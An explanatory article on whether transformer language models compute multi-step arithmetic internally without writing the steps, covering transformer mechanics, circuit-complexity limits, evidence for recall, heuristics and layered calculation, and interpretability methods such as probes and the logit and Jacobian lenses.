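# Whether language models evaluate arithmetic and algebra without writing out the steps

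## What does it mean to evaluate an expression without writing the steps?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text one small piece at a time. When asked for the value of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model can write the working first (4 + 17 is 21, twice 21 is 42, and 7 more makes 49). Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this working a chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model can also give a direct answer, writing 49 with nothing before it. In implicit evaluation, the model works out the value in its internal states and never writes the intermediate values, here 21 and 42. A correct direct answer does not establish implicit evaluation, because the 49 could also come from memory or from a few rough rules that happen to give the right value.

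The difference matters to anyone who reads a model's written steps to learn how it reached its answer. Wei and colleagues described these steps as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. If a model can reach 49 without writing 21, then a 21 that it does write may or may not have been part of the calculation that produced the answer.

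### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a number or part of a number. The prompt "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =" is ten tokens if 17 counts as one and the spaces are left out.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. After any layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the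 layers so far have added, and information stays in it unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). An attention head reads information from the residual stream of one token and writes it into the stream of another. The feed-forward block is a bank of neurons that works on one position at a time. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator of an arithmetic problem to the last position, the equals sign. The feed-forward blocks from layer 16 onwards, about halfway up, then build the answer there.

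After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in the prediction of one token. To produce longer text, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again.

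Two restrictions on the flow of information matter for arithmetic. The first is that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the equals sign can use what has formed at the closing bracket before it, but not the reverse. New text never changes the states at earlier positions, so the software can store what attention needs from them at each layer and reuse it in later passes. This store is called the key-value cache, and *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the standard transformer's record of its context.

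The other restriction is depth. Attention in layer 20 can read what earlier positions held when they entered layer 20, but it can't use a result that first forms in layer 25, at any position. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that written tokens are the only path in a transformer from later layers back to earlier ones. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the longest chain of steps a standard transformer can carry out between one readable token and the next is therefore proportional to its number of layers.

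### Two routes to 49

When a model writes out the steps, it produces "4 + 17 = 21" token by token, with a forward pass for each token. The 21 then enters the next pass at the bottom layer as input, just like the 4 and the 17. Doubling it takes a single multiplication, and by the time the model has to add 7, the 42 is in its input too. No pass needs to perform more than one operation. The gains that Wei and colleagues measured are consistent with this. For the largest models they tried, written steps more than doubled the score on a set of multi-step word problems, while on problems that need only one step, they barely improved the score or lowered it.

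On the direct route, the prompt ends with the equals sign and the next token has to be 49. If 21 and 42 exist at all, they exist as patterns in the residual streams. It is not certain that 4 and 17 are to be added until the closing bracket, because "(4 + 17" could continue with "× 3". So 21 could form at the bracket, and later positions could fetch it by attention. Alternatively, attention could carry all four numbers to the equals sign, where 21 would form in one band of layers, 42 in a higher band, and 49 near the top. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the three values appeared in this order at the last position in Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. In both arrangements, if the model forms 42 by doubling 21, it must do so in a higher layer than the one where 21 appeared, even if the work is spread over several positions.

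There is a further possibility, which is that no pattern for 21 forms anywhere.

### Recall, partial rules and calculation

A model that answers directly may be recalling a stored result. This is plausible for one-digit sums, since there are only a hundred pairs of digits and people memorize the sums too. It is much less plausible for whole expressions, because four numbers between 0 and 99 give 100 million expressions of the form (a + b) × c + d, most of which presumably appear nowhere in a model's training text. Recall could explain correct answers to the few that are common in textbooks, but not to the rest.

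A model can also reach a direct answer by combining partial rules, none of which determines the result alone. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. Each adds a little to the score of 158, which ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and distinguish it from both memorisation and an algorithm like the one children learn for column addition.

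The same could happen with the longer expression. Rounding 4 + 17 to 20, doubling it and adding 7 gives an estimate of 47. The last digits alone give 1 for 4 + 17, 2 after doubling, and 9 after adding 7. The number near 47 that ends in 9 is 49, which is the right answer, and this method reaches it without computing 21 or 42. The method is fragile, because an estimate of 43 instead of 47 would have made the answer 39.

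In step-by-step calculation across layers, the model forms 21, uses it to form 42, and uses that to form 49. This is calculation because each step depends on the one before. If someone replaced the 21 with a 22 inside the model, the answer should change to 51.

Remembering an answer, applying a rough rule and calculating are less separate than they sound, and most of the disagreement in the literature comes from that. They overlap partly because the scores for the next token come from a residual stream that is itself a sum, so all three can add to the score of 49 in the same pass. Training also rewards the right token whichever route produces it, which creates no pressure to remove a second route that works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports two routes running together outside arithmetic. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the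 capital of the state containing Dallas is", part of the computation goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skips Texas runs alongside it.

Recall and rough rules can also be parts of a larger procedure that works for many pairs of numbers. For 36 + 59, the same model runs two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, and the other uses what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together they yield 95. The lookup features can be reused in longer expressions. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but the pending multiplication activates other features that use the 9 as an intermediate value to reach 27. Lindsey and colleagues get a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so these cases are evidence that such mixtures occur but don't show how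 common they are.

Whether a mechanism looks like a collection of separate rules or like a calculation depends partly on whether one examines a single neuron or a few thousand together. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that each handle one digit position of a three-digit sum. Overwriting the units group, for example, tends to change the last digit of the answer and leave the others alone. Inside these groups they found neurons of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues describe. A neuron for results between 900 and 999 was in the hundreds group, where its rule amounts to "the first digit is 9", and a neuron for even results was in the units group. On this reading, the partial rules are parts of a digit-by-digit calculation. Baeumel and colleagues examined only twenty neurons per group and layer and call the result preliminary,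 but the point about scale does not depend much on that number.

### One forward pass, and no written steps

A direct answer can take one forward pass or several, depending on how it is split into tokens. If the vocabulary has a token for 49, the model produces that answer in one pass. If the vocabulary has only single digits, the model produces 4 in one pass and 9 in the next. The second pass takes the 4 as input and can read the stored states from the first, even though the model writes nothing but the answer.

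Producing an answer as a single token is a different task from producing it digit by digit. Baeumel and colleagues illustrate this with 347 + 231. Llama 3 has a token for 578, so it must compute all three digits at once. Google's Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so its first pass need only produce the 5 and can leave the rest for later, which it seems to do. When they examined Gemma 2 9B at the point where it predicts the first digit, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller group for the tens that faded in the later layers, and none for the units.

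Models can put off only some of the work in this way, because they write the leading digit first while carries move from right to left. For example, 347 + 252 is 599 but 347 + 253 is 600, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. A model that looks only one digit ahead, to the tens, cannot determine whether the first digit is 5 or 6.

A model can also make many forward passes without writing any steps. As a control, Wei and colleagues had two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, write a row of dots as long as the equation that the problem called for, and then the answer. Such filler tokens allow extra passes but carry no information about the problem. Accuracy stayed about the same as for direct answers, though these were models from 2022 and the result may not hold for later ones. An experiment can therefore keep written steps out of the text without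 limiting the computation to one forward pass.

The number of passes an answer takes depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen among the models that split numbers into single digits; newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Ten factorial, 3628800, therefore takes seven passes in Qwen and three in Llama 3.1, which splits it into 362, 880 and 0.

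That last split looks odd because Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into the 8B version of that model, explains that this makes a token's place value depend on the length of the number. The token 123 stands for 123 tens in 1234, 123 hundreds in 12345 and 123 thousands in 123456, so the model has to find where a number ends before it can tell the place value of its first token. Commas fix this by splitting a number such as 3,628,800 into groups that line up with thousands and millions. *Tokenization counts* (2024) used commas this way to compare grouping from the left with grouping from the right on the same addition problems. The direction changed how accurately OpenAI's models of the time added, though the gap narrowed in larger models. It makes no difference for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where no number has more than two digits, so the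 only remaining difference is whether 49 is one token or two.

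## How many steps of arithmetic can one forward pass hold?

The fixed number of layers limits how many steps a forward pass can do in sequence, with each step using the result of the last. A pass can do far more independent operations in parallel, because each layer processes all the token positions at once, with thousands of neurons at each. How much arithmetic fits into a pass therefore depends less on the total number of operations than on how many must be done in sequence, which varies with the method of calculation.

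The polynomial p(x) = 2x³ − 3x² + x − 5 has the value 79 at x = 4. Horner's rule, the standard method for evaluating a polynomial with few operations, rewrites it as ((2x − 3)x + 1)x − 5 and works from the inside out. The innermost bracket gives 5, the next gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, and the last step gives 21 × 4 − 5 = 79. Each value after the first depends on the one before it. The alternative is to compute the powers of 4 and add up the terms at the end. If every operation takes two numbers and independent operations share a level, the two methods compare as follows.

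| Level | Horner's rule | Powers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 and 4 − 5 = −1 |
| 2 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 4 × 16 = 64 and 3 × 16 = 48 |
| 3 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 64 = 128 and −1 − 48 = −49 |
| 4 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 128 − 49 = 79 |
| 5 | 21 × 4 = 84 | |
| 6 | 84 − 5 = 79 | |

Horner's rule takes six operations on six levels, and using the powers takes seven operations on four. The difference in levels grows quickly with the degree. For a polynomial of degree 100, Horner's rule needs 200 levels. Using the powers needs about 15: seven to form them, one to multiply by the coefficients and seven to add up the 101 terms in pairs. This takes about 300 operations instead of 200, but the extra operations matter little in a network that does thousands of things at once.

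### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists use circuits to separate the total work in a computation from the number of steps that must be done one after another. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. Given 110011, a gate that tests for at most three ones outputs 0, because there are four. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n.

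TC0 is the class of problems that families of threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input length n. NC1 circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow in proportion to log n, so doubling the input length allows a few more levels. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can do a threshold gate's counting.

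Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the model stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. Real models use 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length, which is a stricter limit once n is large enough. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, extended the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

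The proofs build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and join these circuits together, a common pattern that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The circuits use threshold gates because attention averages over n positions, which means adding n numbers at once. The circuit for one layer has constant depth, and so does a stack of 32 or 96 of them. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to transformers processing all positions in parallel, which also makes them quick to train, and suspect that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

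### Nested brackets

Adding or multiplying two numbers is well within TC0, but evaluating expressions with brackets may not be. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered expressions of any length built from numbers, the four operations and brackets. The arithmetic is modulo a prime p such as 7, so the values stay small and the answer is always one token. They proved that if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, then for any number of layers L and any polynomial Q, there is an input length n at which every limited-precision transformer with L layers and vectors of at most Q(n) entries fails to answer some expression directly. With a fixed number of layers, wider vectors therefore don't help unless the width grows faster than every polynomial.

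The proof relies on arithmetic being able to express logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B and "not A" becomes 1 − A. A model that could evaluate every arithmetic expression could therefore evaluate every logical formula. Formula evaluation is among the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that a constant-depth solution to it would give one for every other problem in the class.

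Some brackets can be removed by multiplying out, though. (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 becomes 8 + 34 + 7, which gives 49 without first computing 4 + 17. Horner's nested form of a polynomial multiplies out to the sum of powers in the same way. This works because the nesting is on one side only, so each new bracket adds just one multiplier and one term. When long brackets stand on both sides of the multiplication signs, the number of products grows much faster. Multiplying ((a + b)(c + d) + (e + f)(g + h)) by another bracket of the same form turns 16 numbers into 64 products. Continuing the pattern gives 16,384 products for 64 numbers and more than a billion for 256. This growth is too fast for a circuit of polynomial size, and nobody knows another way to flatten such expressions to a constant depth.

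Nobody has proved that there is no such way, either. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of TC0 from NC1 as widely believed but unproven. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still listed lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem, with no explicit bound known once the depth exceeds a small constant. Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, and *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, called it the year's most important result in complexity theory so far. The proof is about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require, so it doesn't settle how deep a threshold circuit must be.

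The theorem of Feng and colleagues is also hard to apply in practice, because it guarantees that a 96-layer model fails at some input length but doesn't specify whether that length is 50 tokens or 50 million. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise warn that their own result holds only for long enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on short ones.

### Long products and factorials

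Many of the multiplications in a long product can be done in parallel, even though the product looks as sequential as a nested expression. Working from left to right, 8! takes seven multiplications in a row. Multiplying in pairs takes three levels: 2, 12, 30 and 56, then 24 and 1,680, then 40,320. In a 2002 paper that Chiang cites, Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved that multiplying n whole numbers of n bits each is in TC0, so the depth can stay constant as n grows, rather than growing logarithmically as it does with pairing.

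The trick is to turn multiplication into addition. For example, 5! = 120 can be computed modulo 7, where every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The factors 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 3², 3¹, 3⁴ and 3⁵. Their exponents add up to 12, and 3¹² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7. The same method gives remainders of 10 modulo 11 and 3 modulo 13, and 120 is the only number from 0 to 1,000 with all three remainders. A circuit can look up the exponents in small tables, add them with threshold gates, and work on all the primes at once. The difficult part of the proof is converting the remainders back to ordinary digits.

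This holds for whole numbers but probably not for everything that can be multiplied. Multiplying shuffles of five cards means carrying them out one after another, and this problem belongs to a family that *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* names as candidates for being in NC1 but outside TC0.

It follows that a circuit of constant depth can evaluate a polynomial from its written-out coefficients by computing all the powers, multiplying each by its coefficient and adding the results. Such a circuit can also compute n!, a product of n known numbers, as long as n isn't much larger than the length of the input. (1000! has 2,568 digits, so a model needs many passes just to write it down.) For small n, a model can simply store the answers, since 1! to 20! are only twenty numbers. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect failure on either task, and experiments are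 needed to find out whether models really evaluate factorials and polynomials internally.

### What 32 or 80 layers are enough for

In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how many lookups a model can chain in one forward pass. The prompt lists pairs such as a→b, b→c and c→d in any order, and the model must follow the chain from a given start. It can follow more than one step per layer because different positions work in parallel. While one position joins a→b to b→c, another can join c→d to d→e, and the next layer can join the longer pieces. Given wide enough vectors, they find that the maximum for L attention layers lies between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps, which is three or four steps for three layers and between 511 and 9,841 for ten. A three-layer model that they trained reached the predicted maximum.

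The same method can work for arithmetic, because two steps can be merged before the starting value is known. For example, "double it" and "add 7" combine into the single rule x → 2x + 7. Merging neighboring rules in pairs reduces a chain of eight to four, then two, then one. Modulo a small prime, the coefficients of the merged rules also stay small.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check in one reading. Keeping a running total modulo 7 is one such task. By their calculation, 32 layers suffice for strings of 107 symbols and 80 layers for strings of about 440,000. In their experiments, the depth models needed to learn such tasks closely matched the theory. Making the model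 wider instead of deeper would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

These figures are for values from a small fixed set. Ordinary whole numbers get longer as a calculation goes on, and an exact multiplication may itself use up several layers, so one pass can probably hold far fewer steps of ordinary arithmetic or algebra. Brown-Cohen and colleagues provide an upper limit by counting the longest possible chain of elementary operations in one pass of Google's Gemma 3 models, which is at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. This count includes individual multiplications and pairwise additions inside the network, so it corresponds to far fewer steps of ordinary arithmetic. By the same count, a toy network with two hidden layers of four neurons has a depth of 9.

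### Written steps, filler tokens and loops

A chain of thought adds "effective depth" in proportion to its length. Feng and colleagues showed how to build a five-layer transformer that evaluates the nested expressions from their theorem, up to any chosen length, by writing out its steps. At each step it carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. With Horner's method, the model would write 5, 21 and 79, doing one multiplication and one addition for each.

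In theory, a few written steps make no difference. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a model that writes a number of tokens proportional to log n is still in TC0. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of prediction on four arithmetic problems in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. On the three that are inherently serial, their transformers could represent the correct function only with a chain of thought.

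Filler tokens give the model more positions to work in, but they don't add layers between the question and the answer. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0, which was previously known only as an upper bound. The proof uses a slightly idealised form of attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that the choice of attention and the width of the model hardly matter. Precision does matter, because with a constant number of bits the class drops to AC0, whose circuits have no threshold gates. So filler tokens could give a model space for 16, 64 and the other terms of the polynomial, but they couldn't reduce the number of sequential steps in Horner's method.

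Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, give a case where the extra width helps. They trained a four-layer model to decide whether any three vectors in a list add up to zero modulo 10. With dots before the answer, it reached 100 percent, but without them it failed even after five times as much training. At each dot, the model can add one pair of vectors and check the list for a third that brings the sum to zero. Although the network could represent this method, it learned to use it only when the training data also contained written solutions with the same parallel structure. Ordinary step-by-step solutions did not teach it to use the dots.

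Running the same block of layers repeatedly adds depth without writing out any steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a padded transformer that repeats its middle layers about log n times, where n is the input length, can solve every problem in TC1, the version of TC0 with logarithmic depth. Those problems include evaluating logical formulas, so such a transformer can handle nested brackets.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares written steps with latent ones, in which a model feeds its own vectors back in place of words. The number of written steps sufficient for a calculation grows with its number of operations, while the number of latent steps grows with its number of levels. At one step per operation or level, the powers in the table above take seven written steps or four latent ones, and Horner's rule takes six of either kind.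 The comparison somewhat favors latent steps, because it assumes that the model grows with the size of the calculation so that one state can hold a whole level.

### Do feed-forward blocks only store patterns?

The positive results above hold only if the layers can carry out exact operations. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that feed-forward blocks can't. In Zhang's account, after "43 × 78 =", attention can only average what is already in the prompt, so it can represent the task but not the answer, and the feed-forward block has to supply 3354. Zhang assumes ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A network of these can compute only functions made of straight pieces, and x × y is not one. Zhang concludes that the model has to learn a stored table of patterns and results instead.

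Zhang is right about the straight pieces but draws too strong a conclusion from them. A model needs correct products only for whole numbers within some range. Since 4xy equals (x + y)² − (x − y)², it can get these products from squares, and a function made of straight pieces can pass exactly through the square of every whole number in a range. For 43 and 78, the two squares are 14,641 and 1,225, and a quarter of their difference is 3,354. About 400 ReLU neurons are enough to get all 10,000 products of whole numbers from 0 to 99 right this way, without any neuron storing a product.

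The argument has other problems too. Attention applies learned matrices as well as averaging, and its output can point in directions that none of the input vectors had. Feng and colleagues proved that feed-forward layers with a smoother type of neuron can both multiply and hold lookup tables. Zhang acknowledges that the theory covers only ReLU networks, but the experiments use LLaMA-2-7B, whose gated neurons multiply two computed values directly. That model also writes numbers digit by digit, so no single pass has to produce all of 3354.

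As evidence, Zhang measured how similar each layer's state was to the final layer's as that model did additions and multiplications. The similarity rises from about 0.07 to 0.48, which Zhang takes as a sign of gradual pattern fitting. But a calculation spread over many layers would probably produce a similar curve, and Zhang tested only ten problems per operation.

*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) proves that a transformer without written steps can memorise all expressions modulo p up to any given length. Memorising N items generally takes a number of parameters roughly proportional to N, unless the items have some structure to exploit. At one parameter per item, which is only a rough guide, memorising the 100 million expressions of the form (a + b) × c + d with two-digit numbers would take 100 million parameters, which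 a large model has room for. Each further two-digit number multiplies the number of expressions by 100, so expressions with six numbers would take a trillion parameters. The model would also have to be trained on nearly all of them. A plain lookup table is therefore a poor explanation if a model gets most six-number expressions right, though partial rules of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues found could still explain it.

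Zhang's argument survives only as a suspicion that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, may learn patterns instead of a calculation even where the network has room for one. No theorem in this area rules that out, because the theorems are about which weights exist and don't cover which ones training finds. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to trained models a central challenge for the field, and for now only experiments on the models themselves can show what they do.

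## How can hidden calculation be told apart from recall and guessing?

The simplest tests use only a model's answers, so anyone can run them on a commercial model. They are good at ruling out recall but much weaker at distinguishing calculation from a set of rough rules, which is why researchers also examine and alter the model's internal states.

### Tests that use only the answers

To get a direct answer, the experimenter has to stop the model from writing out intermediate steps. Telling the model to reply with only the number often works, but a model trained to show its steps may still write them out, and some models write a long chain of thought that the user never sees. Prefilling is more reliable. The experimenter switches off any separate reasoning, starts the model's reply with "Answer:", and lets the model continue. Someone still has to read the outputs, because a model can write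 out "21 × 2 + 7" before the result. A wrong answer may also come from the unfamiliar format rather than the arithmetic. Including a few solved examples in the prompt, each with only its final answer, reduces that problem.

Testing a model with random numbers helps rule out recall. If a model had memorised a million of the 100 million expressions of the form (a + b) × c + d with numbers from 0 to 99, it would recall about one in a hundred from a random sample, so recall could not explain a score of 60 percent. The test is much weaker with one-digit numbers, because there are only 10,000 such expressions and the training text could contain most of them. It can't be used for a fixed expression such as 10!, which has no fresh version. It also rules out recall only of whole expressions, so a model may still remember that 4 + 17 is 21.

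A model's training text may include published test problems and their answers, so researchers need to check for this contamination. If the text is public, they can search it. If not, they can rewrite the problems in a way that keeps the steps the same, such as changing (17 + 4) × 2 + 7 to 2 × (4 + 17) + 7. A model that calculates should do about as well on the rewritten problems, so a sharp drop in accuracy suggests that it had memorized the originals.

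If a model is calculating, its accuracy should also fall as problems get harder. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, accuracy will be 86 percent on three-step problems and 74 percent on six-step ones. Accuracy from recall need not follow this curve, so a flat curve suggests memorised items, unless accuracy is near 100 percent, which may mean that every problem was easy for the model. A falling curve is ambiguous too, because longer expressions are rarer in training text and a model is less likely to have memorised them. A better test compares problems that are equally rare but differ in difficulty. For example, (31 + 42) × 6 + 15 and (38 + 47) × 6 + 15 have the same length, but only the second needs a carry inside the brackets.

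Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones. The value of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 is 49, so an answer of 45 suggests that the model ignored the brackets, and 42 suggests that it left out the last addition. A larger multiplier makes slips inside the brackets easier to identify. The value of (38 + 26) × 9 + 15 is 591, and a slip of 1 or 2 in the brackets puts the answer off by 9 or 18. A model that calculates but sometimes gets the first sum wrong would therefore miss by a multiple of 9 far more often than the one time in nine expected by chance. A model that estimates the size of the answer and works out the last digit separately would tend to miss by 10 or 20. Distinguishing the two methods takes many errors, and a model whose rough rules are good enough won't make many.

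### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts one quantity from the model's internal states. To look for a + b, the experimenter generates, say, 5,000 random expressions, runs each through the model and saves the residual stream at the equals sign after layer 20. Each saved vector is labeled with the correct sum, which is 21 in the running example. The experimenter then fits a linear regression on 4,000 of the vectors, predicting the sum as a weighted total of each vector's entries, and tests it on the other 1,000. Repeating this at every layer shows where the sum becomes readable.

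If the probe predicts the sum on unseen examples, the sum can be decoded from the vector, but the model may never have computed it. Attention brings information about both 4 and 17 to the equals sign. If one direction in the vector there encodes the first number and another encodes the second, the probe's regression can do the addition itself.

The product (a + b) × c is harder to fake in this way, because no weighted total of a, b and c equals it. But with numbers up to 99, the product usually runs into the thousands, and the final answer, (a + b) × c + d, exceeds it by at most 99, so a probe that reads the answer will seem to read the product as well. The experimenter can avoid this by comparing expressions with the same answer. For example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and (3 + 5) × 6 + 1 both equal 49, so a probe that distinguishes their products, 42 and 48, can't be relying on the answer.

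The usual remedy for an over-powerful probe is a control task, which the same kind of probe should fail unless it memorises or computes the answers itself. In one version, each pair of numbers gets an arbitrary label, such as 63 for 4 and 17, which a probe can predict only by memorising it. If the probe predicts these labels almost as well as it predicts real sums, the experimenter should switch to a simpler probe. This control doesn't detect a probe that does the addition itself, because even a very simple probe can add. To test for that, the experimenter can train the same probe on a sum the model doesn't need, such as b + d, which is 24 in this example. If the probe reads 24 as easily as 21, its results are no evidence that the model computed 21.

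A probe that passes its controls still shows only that a value is present, not that the model uses it. A July 2026 paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives an example from outside arithmetic. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and could read the word "Spanish" from its internal states both when it had to name the language and when it had to continue the text. When they replaced Spanish with French inside the model, it named French as the language but still continued the passage in Spanish.

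*JLence*, a reproduction on open models with up to 9 billion parameters, did not find this split. The same exchange also turned the continuation into French in those models. The gap between what can be read from a model and what the model uses may therefore differ between models, so researchers have to test for use each time.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A probe requires the experimenter to choose in advance which quantity to look for, whereas a lens needs no labels because it translates an internal state into the model's vocabulary. The blogger nostalgebraist described the first one, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's last operations to it: a rescaling, the fixed matrix that scores every token (written W_U), and softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly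 what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens works well in late layers and badly in early ones, where the model may encode the same information along different directions. *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top token from layer 22 to layer 24.

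The J-lens first translates the early state into the coordinates of the final layer. To build the translation for layer l, one works out how a tiny change in each entry of the state h_l would move each entry of the final state, at the same token position and at later ones. The results form a square table called a Jacobian. If raising one entry by 0.01 raises another by 0.03, the table has a 3 in that place. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables on 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each and took the average, written E:

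J_l = E[∂h_final/∂h_l]

The readout multiplies the state by this table and then applies the model's usual last operations:

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Here norm is the rescaling. If J_l left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens again.

The averaging matters because a single prompt doesn't separate what a pattern represents from how the model is using it. Suppose a middle layer holds a pattern for 21 while the model processes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Strengthening the pattern in this prompt mostly affects the scores of 49 and nearby numbers, because the model is about to write the answer. A Jacobian from this prompt alone would therefore link the pattern to 49. In other texts, the same pattern might represent an age, a date or a price, and strengthening it would have different effects. In all these texts, though, a stronger pattern makes the model more likely to write 21 at some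 point, and this effect remains after averaging.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, including one on the order of operations. Each prompt had a known middle step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets, by a large margin on the order of operations and a small one on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens, an earlier improvement on the logit lens from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), did worst. It trains a translation for each layer to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer too early. On a question with the middle step "Mars" and the answer "red", its top token was "red" from 38 percent of the way up the network. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it might show 49 early instead of 21.

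The J-lens has one vector per token in the vocabulary, so it can display only concepts that fit into a single token. It can find 21 if the vocabulary has a token for that number, but if the model splits numbers into digits, 21 has no vector of its own. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a "template lens", which averages the model's states just before it writes a given word. This lens can recover "photosynthesis" where the J-lens shows only "phot", but it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses the single-token limitation.

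Both the absence and the presence of a number in a J-lens readout can mislead. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, so a value's absence there means little. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analysed the J-lens mathematically and concluded that it mainly reads a few concepts that the model is likely to express soon. A 49 just before the model answers is therefore expected. A 21 is more interesting because the model never writes it, but the lens alone can't show that the answer depends on it.

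### Outside checks of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is persuaded that models store some intermediate results in a form that the J-lens can read, and that the J-lens reads them better than the logit lens does. But Nanda expects many false positives and thinks the J-lens is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

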